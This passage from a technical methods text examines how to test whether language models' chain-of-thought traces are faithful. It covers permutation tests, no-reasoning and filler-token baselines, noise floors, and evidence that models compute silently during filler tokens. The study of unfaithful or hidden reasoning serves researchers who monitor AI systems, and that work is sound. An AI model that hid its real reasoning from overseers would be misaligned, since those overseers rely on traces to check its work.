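The choice of trace hardly matters for question 4, so the model can apparently answer it from the question alone. The original pairing is on the diagonal and totals −1.4. The totals for the other 23 pairings range from −9.3 to −2.7, and the average over all 24 is −6.15. The original has the highest total, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

The p-value of 1/24 is the smallest that a table of this size can give, and it would have been the same if the model's own traces had raised the probability of the right answer a thousandfold. With three questions, the minimum would be 1/6, so no result could reach the 5% level.

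Scoring answers as right or wrong would make it even harder to reject the null hypothesis, because several pairings might get all four answers right, and each tie counts against the original pairing. Hemerik and Goeman note that ties often make permutation tests conservative, meaning they reject a true null hypothesis less often than the stated limit allows.

### Keeping length fixed

Suppose that traces 1 and 2 are 40 tokens long, and traces 3 and 4 are 60. The high total for the original pairing might then have something to do with length, for example if harder questions need longer traces. To rule this out, the researcher adds length to s(z) and swaps only traces of equal length. Four pairings remain:

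| Pairing | Total |
|---|---|
| Original | −1.4 |
| Swap 3 and 4 | −2.7 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | −4.6 |
| Both swaps | −5.9 |

The original still ranks first, but the p-value is now 1/4. Although the table is the same, the evidence against the null hypothesis looks much weaker because the restriction has removed most of the comparisons.

This is a stratified permutation test in which traces of equal length form the strata. The number of allowed arrangements is the product of the factorials of the stratum sizes. Ten questions whose traces form five pairs matched on length allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the minimum p-value is about 0.031. If all ten traces had the same length, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements. Each property added to s(z) rules out another trivial explanation but tends to make the strata smaller.

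Exact matches in length are rare, so a researcher may prefer to allow any swap between traces within ten tokens of each other. That set of swaps is not a group, because combining allowed swaps can break the ten-token limit. With traces of 100, 108 and 116 tokens, for example, swapping the first two is allowed and so is swapping the last two, but doing both can move the 116-token trace into the 100-token trace's place. Fixed bins, such as 100 to 119 tokens, solve this but introduce a little inaccuracy, since traces in the same bin still differ slightly in length.

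Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study this trade-off in general. Their null hypothesis is that X and Y are independent given Z, which corresponds here to the answer being independent of the trace given the question and s(z). They cite a theorem that if Z is continuous, no test can control false rejections for every such null distribution and still do better than chance at detecting any dependence. Some assumption is therefore needed, usually that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z, so that observations with similar values of Z are nearly exchangeable.

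Smaller bins make this approximation better but leave fewer rearrangements. Chen and colleagues show that, under their smoothness conditions, even bins of two reduce power by at most a constant factor. That is encouraging for tests on traces, where close matches on several properties may come only in pairs. The researcher has to form the bins from Z alone. For traces, this means matching on length or format before seeing which pairings score well.

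### Several traces per question

Models usually sample their traces at random, so one trace may not represent what a model typically writes for a question. *SIFT* found that over 80% of the instability in its unfaithful-reasoning detectors' verdicts came from the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Drawing several traces per question helps, but those traces are not independent evidence.

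*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 traces from only 60 competition problems, with 100 traces per problem. Suppose a score has a variance of 1 between problems and a variance of 1 between traces for the same problem. The variance of the overall average is then 1/60 + 1/6,000, or about 0.017. Treating the traces as 6,000 independent observations would give 2/6,000, or about 0.0003, and a standard error about seven times too small.

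Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when their data include repeated scans of one person or scans of relatives. They divide the data into exchangeability blocks, as Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) explain in *Multi-level block permutation*. Depending on how the observations are related, a researcher can shuffle them within each block or shuffle whole blocks intact. For traces, each question is a block, and the two kinds of shuffle test different null hypotheses.

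Moving whole blocks gives all 100 traces for one problem to another problem. This tests whether traces help their own question more than others, and it has 60 units rather than 6,000. Shuffling within a block keeps the question fixed and exchanges traces that the model wrote for it. If the exchanged traces also have the same s(z), this directly tests the null hypothesis above. But 100 correct solutions to one problem probably share much of their meaning, so a result near zero might show only that the solutions were alike.

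### Testing an average

Researchers often only want to know whether real traces score higher than surrogates on average. This is a weaker claim than full invariance, and a permutation test that is exact for full invariance can fail badly when used to test it. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that comparing two averages by shuffling the group labels can be invalid even in very large samples if the groups differ in both size and variance.

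Suppose a researcher has scores for 20 real traces and 180 surrogates, from 200 different questions. The true averages are equal, but the real traces have a standard deviation of 3 and the surrogates a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(9/20 + 1/180), or about 0.67. Shuffling the labels moves most of the more variable scores into the larger group, where each score has less effect on the average. The shuffled differences therefore have a standard error of only about 0.32. Using a normal approximation, a test with a nominal 5% error rate would wrongly reject equal averages about 36% of the time.

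Such a rejection would be correct that the distributions differ but wrong about the averages. Chung and Romano point out that it can even get the direction of the difference wrong, which could lead someone to conclude that real traces help when they slightly hurt.

The remedy is to studentize, which means dividing the difference by an estimate of its own standard error, and to recompute both after every shuffle:

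S = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sample standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With this statistic, the false-rejection rate approaches the intended level in large samples even if the variances differ, and the test remains exact if the two distributions are identical. Ritzwoller and colleagues tried the plain and studentized tests on samples of 100 people from US earnings data, after adjusting the data so that men and women had equal averages. The plain test rejected too often, while the studentized test rejected at roughly the intended rate.

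Experiments on traces can usually avoid the problem by using pairs. For each question, the researcher takes the log-probability of the answer after the real trace and subtracts the log-probability after a surrogate made separately for that question. If the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, flipping any of their signs leaves their joint distribution unchanged. With n questions there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, and comparing the real average with the averages under those patterns gives an exact test. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that in large samples the test also works for the hypothesis that the average difference is zero, without symmetry. The differences must be independent, so if a question has several traces, the researcher should average their differences first.

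### The exact null hypothesis is almost always false

Changing any token in the context almost certainly changes a language model's output probabilities a little. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) come close to proving this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that if a model of the standard design starts from random parameters and is trained in the ordinary way, then with probability one, any two different prompts give it different internal states at the last token. The model computes the next token from that state. They also compared 100,000 prompts with each other, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that gave the same state in any model they tried. Storing the parameters at lower precision did not produce any matches either.

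The theorem is about internal states, whereas the probability of a particular answer is a single number that the model computes from them. Two different states could give the same number by coincidence or after rounding. But the null hypothesis is true only if this happens for every answer and every pair of traces with the same s(z), and there is no reason to expect that. If replacing "so" with "thus" in a trace leaves s(z) unchanged, that replacement would probably be enough to refute the null hypothesis.

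Ritzwoller and colleagues quote John Tukey's 1991 remark that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place". Tukey thought it more sensible to start with the direction of the difference. For traces, the size of the difference matters at least as much as its direction.

Suppose real traces raise the log-probability of the answer by 0.01 on average compared with surrogates, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.05, too large to detect the effect. With 100,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.0016, so the effect is more than six standard errors from zero and the p-value is tiny. But the real trace still makes the answer only about 1% more probable, in relative terms, which is too small an effect to show that the reasoning drives the answer.

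The invented table has the opposite problem, a large effect with weak evidence. The correct answer's log-probability is on average 1.58 higher with the question's own trace than with another question's, which makes the answer almost five times as probable. Among traces of equal length, the factor is about three. These factors are more informative than the p-values of 1/24 and 1/4, which depend mostly on the number of possible rearrangements.

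An estimate like this should have an interval computed by resampling questions, not from the spread of the rearranged totals. The interval can also support a claim that a trace does not matter, provided the researcher decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none. A large p-value can't support that claim, because the test may be unable to produce a small one. With four questions and two pairs of equal length, the p-value could not have been below 1/4.

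## Removing the trace: the no-reasoning baseline

The simplest baseline removes the trace. A researcher measures a model's accuracy when it writes a trace, measures it again when the model answers directly, and calls the difference the gain from chain of thought. If a model solves 90% of problems like the one about the pens with a trace and 30% without, the gain is 60 points. An empty trace shares no properties with the real one, so even a gain that large shows only that the answer depends on some property of the trace, which could be its content, its layout or its number of tokens.

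The comparison also depends on three assumptions that often fail: that the model doesn't reason when it answers directly, that it needs a trace for the questions in the test, and that its answers change only because the trace is gone.

### Models that reason anyway

Most researchers get the direct answer by asking the model for it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. They call a baseline that relies only on asking the requested baseline. Their alternative is the forced baseline, in which the researcher writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the reply off after 16 more tokens, too few for much reasoning.

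They compared the two on 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on six larger models and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, the MATH-500 competition problems and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Since small changes in wording affect accuracy, they drew 24 prompt templates at random and averaged each open-weight model's gain across them.

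When asked for the final answer without any working, the 29 models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH-500 questions and 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. On GSM8K this share, called w, ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. A language model that judged a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in 63% of these long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the models were forbidden to show working "under any circumstances", about a third of the answers were still long.

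Qwen4-Max had the highest accuracy of all 36 models on both sets of mathematics questions. On MATH-500 it gave long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. Its gain from chain of thought was 2.7 points against the requested baseline and 16.0 points against the forced one. The model had been writing its reasoning in the requested baseline as well as in the chain-of-thought condition, so the 2.7-point gain understates how much it needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

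Because models do this to different degrees, the choice of baseline also changes how they compare. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five (20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Switching between two random templates under the same baseline reversed the order in only 4% to 8% of pairs. Changing the baseline could also reverse the sign of an effect. Adding five example questions with bare answers lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points under the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. Under the requested baseline, the examples cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4%, removing reasoning that the models would otherwise have written.

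Ariel and colleagues offer a correction that needs only the lengths of the answers. Let C be accuracy with chain of thought, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. If a model's accuracy is C when its requested answer is long and F when it is short, then

R = wC + (1 − w)F, and so C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max, (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 is about 3.4, close to the measured 2.7. When the 29 models were ranked by forced gain on MATH-500, 84 of the 406 pairs of models were in a different order than when ranked by requested gain. Using the corrected gain instead of the forced gain reduced this number to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

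The assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 47% for chain-of-thought answers and 18% for forced answers to the same questions. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, so the long answers are not a random sample.

The correction failed on a fourth set of questions, HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the answers are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, while a limit of 64 tokens missed most of the answers that contained one. Switching baselines reversed 84 pairs, and the correction left 88 in the wrong order. Chain of thought added little on HotpotQA, so small errors were enough to reorder the models.

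### The case against forcing

The forced baseline is imperfect because starting a model's reply and cutting it short does more than remove reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Thinking Inertia*, using yes/no questions. With the reasoning mode off and a strict instruction to answer directly, only 0.12% of replies contained a visible reasoning step. Forcing had almost no visible reasoning left to remove, yet average accuracy across four models fell by another 9 points when they began the reply with "The answer is" and an open box.

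Some of that loss may come from the scoring, which counted only the first box even if the model left it empty or corrected itself afterwards. On open-ended questions, scores were 51 points lower with forcing than with the reasoning mode merely switched off. Lost reasoning presumably explains much of that gap, but the yes/no result is a reason not to attribute all of it to lost reasoning.

Strict format rules can inflate the measured gain from chain of thought. On BIG-Bench Hard, a Mistral model with 8.9 billion parameters scored 18% in the forced condition when Ariel and colleagues accepted only answers in the required format, and 49% when they also accepted correct answers in other formats. The gain was 60 points under the first rule and 34 under the second. Forcing can also raise accuracy. One Qwen model, which rarely wrote long answers on MATH-500 when asked for the answer alone, got 36%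 right under the requested baseline and 51% under the forced one, so forced accuracy isn't a reliable lower bound on requested accuracy.

Switching off a built-in reasoning mode has a similar drawback. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. With reasoning off, the model spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have been silent and missed 3% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning on, those error rates were 23% and 58%. The switch changes the model's default action, so many decisions differ between the two conditions for reasons that may have little to do with the content of any particular trace.

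Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. They recommend reporting w and stating how the direct answer was obtained. For a faithfulness test, I would also prefer to run both baselines, because a conclusion that holds under both is much safer than one that holds under only one.

### Questions the model can answer without a trace

A model that can work out the profit on the pens from the question alone may still answer 150 after an edit to its trace, either because it ignored the trace or because it corrected the false sum. So an unchanged answer on such questions is no evidence that the trace was unfaithful.

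The question-only control identifies such cases. The researcher gives the model each question without a trace, preferably under both baselines, and analyses the questions the model gets right separately from the rest. In an invented test, the model can solve 80 of 100 questions without a trace. Damaging the trace changes 2 of those 80 answers and 13 of the other 20. The overall flip rate of 15% makes dependence look weak, but the rate is 65% on the questions for which the model needed a trace.

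A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer isn't enough to put a question in the solvable group. It would guess the same question correctly five times in a row for about one question in 1,000, provided the researcher shuffles the options each time. Without shuffling, a model that always picks A will appear to know the answer to every question where A is correct.

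*Faithfulness as Information Flow* instead gets a question-only answer by using attention masks to block the route from the trace to the answer. This method doesn't require asking the model for a different kind of reply, but it does require access to the model's internals.

A model that doesn't need a trace may still be influenced by one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four tasks with two possible answers each. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, Gemma 2 9B scored 87.4% without a trace and 87.8% with one. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But given a trace that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. Removing the trace therefore shows only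 whether a model needs it, and a separate test is needed to show whether the model follows it.

Accuracy with a trace does not show how well a model would do without one, so it cannot replace the no-reasoning baseline. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in correct traces by Gemma 2 9B, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a set of exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. They conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but they measure difficulty by accuracy with a trace, which was 86.5% on GSM8K.

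Such models do well on GSM8K only when they can write out their reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 models, including Gemma 2 9B, and found a median GSM8K accuracy of 92% with chain of thought and 26% under the forced baseline. Garcia's small model solved almost none of its word problems from the question alone. Gemma therefore probably couldn't answer most of these questions without writing something. A more likely explanation for the 3.9% is that it redid the calculation in the text after the corrupted step, which the test allowed. In that case the planted error had no effect, but the answer still depended on the written reasoning.

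### Answers that stay the same for other reasons

Lanham and colleagues also used the no-trace condition for a simpler measure of faithfulness, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They took a high share as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because the model apparently didn't need the trace. Among their models, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion looked the most faithful.

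Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on 15 openly available models, all of them now old. Write a₀(x) for the answer to question x without a trace and a₁(x) for the answer with one. Over n questions, the measure is

U = (1/n) Σ 1[a₀(x) = a₁(x)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, scored U = 100% on 500 easy science questions, the score for completely unfaithful reasoning, because it chose the same letters whatever the question. Its accuracy was 23% in both conditions, about what guessing would give. When Bentham and colleagues listed the options in a different order in each condition, the model chose the same answer only 25% of the time. The same change lowered U only from 92% to 89% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

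They therefore divided U by a measure of how often the model picks the same letter after a shuffle of the options. With x̃ for the shuffled question,

N = (1/n) Σ 1[a₀(x) = a₀(x̃)], and normalized unfaithfulness = U / N.

Three idealized models with four options per question show how the ratio behaves:

| Model | U | N | U / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
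| Chooses by content, same answer 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

The ratio can exceed 1 and is not a percentage. It correctly gives the first two models the same low score, although their raw scores are far apart. A more familiar correction is Cohen's kappa, (U − E) / (1 − E), where E is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the random guesser and about 0.87 for the model that chooses by content. It is undefined (0/0) for the model that always picks A, which is appropriate because we can't learn anything about that model's traces from its answers.

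Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalized scores, compared with almost none of the variation in the raw scores (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the normalized scores measured faithfulness.

Some of this link is built in, because two correct answers to the same question must match. If A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies without and with a trace, U must be at least A₀ + A₁ − 1. On the easy science questions, Llama 2 70B scored 92.35% without a trace and 91.80% with one, so U had to be at least 84% however much the model relied on its traces. Dropping the questions that the model can solve without a trace removes this floor, which no correction for chance can do.

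A measure with a different design can avoid this problem. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer, so a model that faithfully follows that reasoning gets the question wrong. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The noise floor

Answers also change when nothing has been altered. A researcher can measure this noise floor by running the same condition twice and calculating the share of answers that differ.

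The noise floor, the rate at which a model changes its answer when an identical prompt is repeated, can be high. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this rate on one logic task with the rate when the second prompt is an equivalent version of the first. GPT-4.1 changed 3.6% of its answers on an identical prompt and 12.1% on an equivalent one, while Qwen3.5-9B changed 35.2% and 42.7%. The increases above the noise floor are therefore 8.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 7.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, whereas the raw flip rates make the Qwen model look more than three times as sensitive to presentation.

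Always choosing the most probable token doesn't guarantee a floor of zero, because rounding can differ from run to run. When Ariel and colleagues reran 50 long outputs from a large Qwen model this way, only one was identical, and nine changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. A Llama model running on software designed to prevent such differences reproduced all 50 outputs exactly.

The floor may also differ between the two conditions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that this kind of variation affects shorter answers less, because fewer tokens are exposed to it. A model that writes a trace has hundreds of chances to diverge, compared with at most 16 under the forced baseline. But a model without a trace may be less sure of its answer, so both conditions are worth rerunning.

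The two floors should be averaged before they are subtracted. Suppose a model answers 150 to the pens problem 90% of the time with a trace and 60% of the time without one, and otherwise answers 174. An answer with a trace and an answer without one will differ with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. The floors are the probabilities that two answers from the same condition differ, which are 0.18 with a trace and 0.48 without. Subtracting only the first floor from 0.42 gives an effect of 0.24, and subtracting only the second gives −0.06, which makes no sense as an effect. Subtracting their average, 0.33, gives 0.09.

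The average is the right choice in general. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k in the two conditions, then the flip rate minus the average of the two floors equals

½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²,

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The reruns have to repeat every random step in the original comparison. If the model wrote a new trace each time, the rerun needs a new trace too, and if the researcher supplied a stored trace, the rerun should use the same one.

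Yang and colleagues use a significance test to check whether editing a prompt changes the answers by more than the noise floor. They draw 10 answers to the original prompt and 10 to the edited one, measure how far the two sets differ, then shuffle the 20 answers between the sets 10,000 times. If the edit has no effect, all 20 answers come from one distribution and are exchangeable, so the permutation test is exact. Questions on which all 20 answers agree contribute nothing to the test.

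They regard this as a weak reference, and an audit of AI agents that call software tools supports that view. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the standard deviation of the score differences between identical reruns was between 0.28 and 1.1 points for three models. Rewording the prompts without changing the request produced standard deviations of 5 to 21 points. An edit to a trace could therefore change scores by much more than identical reruns do and still have no more effect than a harmless rewording.

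## Replacing the trace with filler of the same length

A no-trace baseline removes both the reasoning steps and the extra tokens, so it can't show whether the model needed the steps or only the tokens. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length, such as 40 tokens of dots for a 40-token trace, removes the steps but keeps the token count.

This surrogate keeps only the number of tokens in the trace, so the null hypothesis is that the model answers the same way after any two texts of equal length. If filler changes the answers more often than identical reruns do, something besides length affects them. That may not be the trace's meaning, because filler also removes its vocabulary, fluency, layout and answer line.

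Filler is most useful together with the no-trace baseline. Writing A for accuracy, the gain from a trace splits into two parts:

A(trace) − A(none) = [A(filler) − A(none)] + [A(trace) − A(filler)].

If a model solves 30% of problems without a trace, 40% with filler and 90% with its own trace, length accounts for 10 points of the 60-point gain, and everything the filler removes accounts for the other 50. The three-dot test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* can't separate these effects because its filler has the same length for every trace, so it is closer to a no-trace baseline.

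### What extra tokens can do

A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes every token through a fixed number of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. Dots placed after the question can therefore hold intermediate results that the model uses when it answers, and adding dots gives it more positions in which to compute them.

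When a model writes "12 x 3 = 36", the 36 goes back in at the first layer, and the next step can use every layer to build on it. Dots can't feed a result back this way because they are the same whatever the model has computed, so the whole calculation has to fit into one pass. A trace that the model writes itself therefore adds serial computation as well as the parallel computation that filler adds.

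Theoretical work supports this distinction. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that a transformer with a reasonable amount of filler can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a wide enough circuit of fixed depth can solve. A long enough written trace can take the model beyond that class. Filler still helps within TC⁰. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that, for an input of length n, nᵏ filler tokens provide enough storage to evaluate any formula with k variables in a certain logic. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers with limited numerical precision can compute more functions with filler tokens than without them.

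The difference between parallel and serial computation matters less when the model reads a finished trace. The model processes the trace in one pass, as it does filler, so filler with the same number of tokens gives it about the same amount of computation. Unlike the filler, though, the trace contains the results of the earlier serial work, such as the 36.

### A score without a correction

Some papers report only how often filler changes the answer. *CASE*, for example, uses the score

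FT = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ′ᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the answer to question i with the model's own trace, ŷ′ᵢ is the answer with dots in place of the trace, and M is 500 questions. The paper treats a higher score as a sign of more faithful reasoning. The formula makes no correction for the noise floor or for the number of options. A model that guesses at random under filler will change its answer on half of true/false questions and on three quarters of questions with four options.

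The highest score in the paper's main comparison is 0.998, for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on a set of true/false questions. With its own traces, the model got 78.2% of these questions right. If it had kept giving valid answers under filler, changing 99.8% of them would have cut its accuracy to about 22%, far below random guessing, and losing useful reasoning would not do that. More likely, many replies under filler were neither "true" nor "false", which the formula counts as changed answers.

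Another result in the same paper shows that the filler score can rise while the answer becomes less sensitive to what the trace says. CASE is a method for making models rely on their traces, partly by blocking the answer's attention to the question. On the true/false questions, a Llama model's filler score rose from 0.326 with none of the question blocked to 0.950 with all of it blocked. Over the same range, the share of answers that changed when the researchers inserted a counterfactual trace fell from 0.992 to 0.746. When the question is blocked and filler replaces the trace, the model has little left to answer from, so a high filler score is almost guaranteed.

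### From no gain to some gain

In the original filler test, Lanham and colleagues varied the filler's length from zero to that of the longest of 100 traces sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of their eight tasks, and on two of them it fell slightly with longer filler. They suggested that the model may have seen few such sequences in training. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of a trace, which was fair for that model and those tasks.

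Pfau and colleagues then showed that transformers can learn to use filler. They trained a small model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three digit strings in a list have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 100% with filler and 66%, close to guessing, without it. On an easier puzzle about pairs, it scored 93.6% with filler and 78.7% without.

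Dots suit 3SUM because the work divides into independent pieces. The model can add the first and second strings at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on. At the next layer, it can check at each dot whether some third string brings the sum to zero. At the answer position, it then only needs to check whether any dot succeeded.

The model learned to use filler only if its training data also included written traces that listed the pair sums in this parallel form. Training on filler alone left accuracy at about 71%, no better than without filler. When the written traces worked step by step, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the model failed to use filler in eight of nine training runs. Ordinary reasoning text is mostly step-by-step, so there was good reason to doubt that a model trained on it would benefit from filler.

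Greenblatt (2025) reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that some larger models benefit from filler without special training. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gained nothing. On arithmetic, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. A researcher who had tried only counting would have concluded that extra tokens harm that model.

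### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions and counting the variables in code. Their 17 kinds of filler included counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states, lorem ipsum, dots and random characters. Each filler was the same for every question, so it could carry no information about the answer. They matched the fillers by token count because words and numbers take up different numbers of tokens. Counting from 1 to 100, for example, takes about 200 tokens.

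Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended heavily on the model and task. These are the results for counting from 1 to 100, with ten worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
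| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain more, 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. Baherwani and colleagues could not write the start of the model's reply, so it often wrote out its reasoning. They discarded those replies, roughly 90% of the total, and the problems that remained were probably easier than average. This bias can be large. With filler, Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on arithmetic when they discarded replies with visible reasoning, but 57.0% when they forced a direct answer.

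The best kind of filler also depended on the prompt. With no examples (zero-shot), random numbers and digits of pi lowered the multiplication accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. With ten examples (10-shot), they were among the most helpful fillers, and the fillers that had helped most in the zero-shot setting did worst. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered zero-shot accuracy, while all 17 raised 10-shot accuracy, by an average of 2.1 points. The examples contained the same filler as the test question, so the model may have learned from them to give an answer after a string of digits. Without examples, it may have treated the digits as part of the problem.

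These differences are small, and reporting only the best of 17 fillers will overstate the gain. Baherwani and colleagues therefore put more weight on effects that recur across settings than on any single comparison.

### Filler that breaks the format

Some fillers had a far larger effect, but only because they made the model abandon the short answer format and write at great length. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples and no filler. Adding 100 tokens of Fibonacci numbers changed its accuracy by 1.5 points. Adding animal names, fruits or the NATO alphabet reduced it to zero, and repeating the word "pause" lowered it by 79 points. Even a filler with only a quarter animal names caused the change in format.

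In a faithfulness test, this failure would look like strong evidence of faithfulness. If a researcher replaced the model's traces with animal names, nearly every answer would change and the formula in *CASE* would give a score close to 1, even though the model might have ignored all of its original traces. The researcher should therefore check whether replies under filler have a valid format, and report the share that fail this check separately from the share that change to another valid answer.

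### Does the model work on the question during the filler?

A gain from filler may not come from the model using the extra positions to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B by blocking attention from the filler to everything before it, so that the filler positions had no access to the question. In the zero-shot setting, the model solved 57.3% of multiplication problems without filler, 60.9% with counting as filler, and 60.7% with the same filler and attention blocked.

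The filler positions had no access to the question, so they cannot have computed anything about it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from a change in token positions or in how the model spreads its attention. Adding tokens between a question and its answer changes both at once. A gain from filler is evidence that length matters, but it does not show that the model is reasoning silently.

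In other cases, the model does seem to work on the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the large open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal states at the filler positions from one question (the donor) into the run for the other. On average, this moved the donor question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs. In 13% of pairs, the model gave the donor question's answer. The filler positions must therefore have held information about the specific question.

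The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Position probably matters in both. Filler placed before the question did little or nothing for Claude Opus 4.5 or the models Brauer and colleagues tested, as expected if the model uses filler to process a question it has already read. But an effect of spacing between question and answer would produce the same pattern, so the copying experiment is stronger evidence.

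Order also matters, at least for DeepSeek, which scored about 10 points lower on the questions about facts with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. It scored about as well with dots as with ordered counting, so no particular content seems necessary, as long as the sequence doesn't disrupt the model.

A result against one kind of filler may therefore not hold against another. A researcher who claims that a trace contributes more than its length should test several kinds, chosen in advance, and drop those that break the answer format. The most demanding comparison is with the filler that gives the highest accuracy, provided the researcher picks it on a separate set of questions. If real traces beat only a filler that disrupts the model's answers, the comparison gives little information about the traces.

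### Keeping the content and changing the length

Another approach is to keep the reasoning the same and vary the number of words used to express it, which *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) does in two ways.

In their main experiment, they drew many traces from each of 25 models on the same questions. They then paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers in the traces hidden. For the pens, the short trace might give the three equations, and the long one might explain each of them in a sentence. The model had written both traces itself, so both were natural for it.

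Without the pairing, longer traces tend to be less accurate, because models write more when they struggle. With it, most of that difference disappeared. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the longer trace minus that of the shorter one was:

- −0.005 for 13 independently trained reasoning models, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to just below zero;
- +0.019 for five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.027;
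- +0.004 for five models without reasoning training, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.023.

So length made almost no difference for the independently trained models and added about two percentage points for the DeepSeek ones. When Wang and Reid replaced the judge with Claude Opus 4.8, the first two figures became −0.007 and +0.032. They also had a language model, which was not told which trace was right, label what the additional text did. Restating and elaborating made no difference to whether the longer trace won. In the DeepSeek pairs where the longer trace won, the additional text more often checked a result or substituted it back into the problem.

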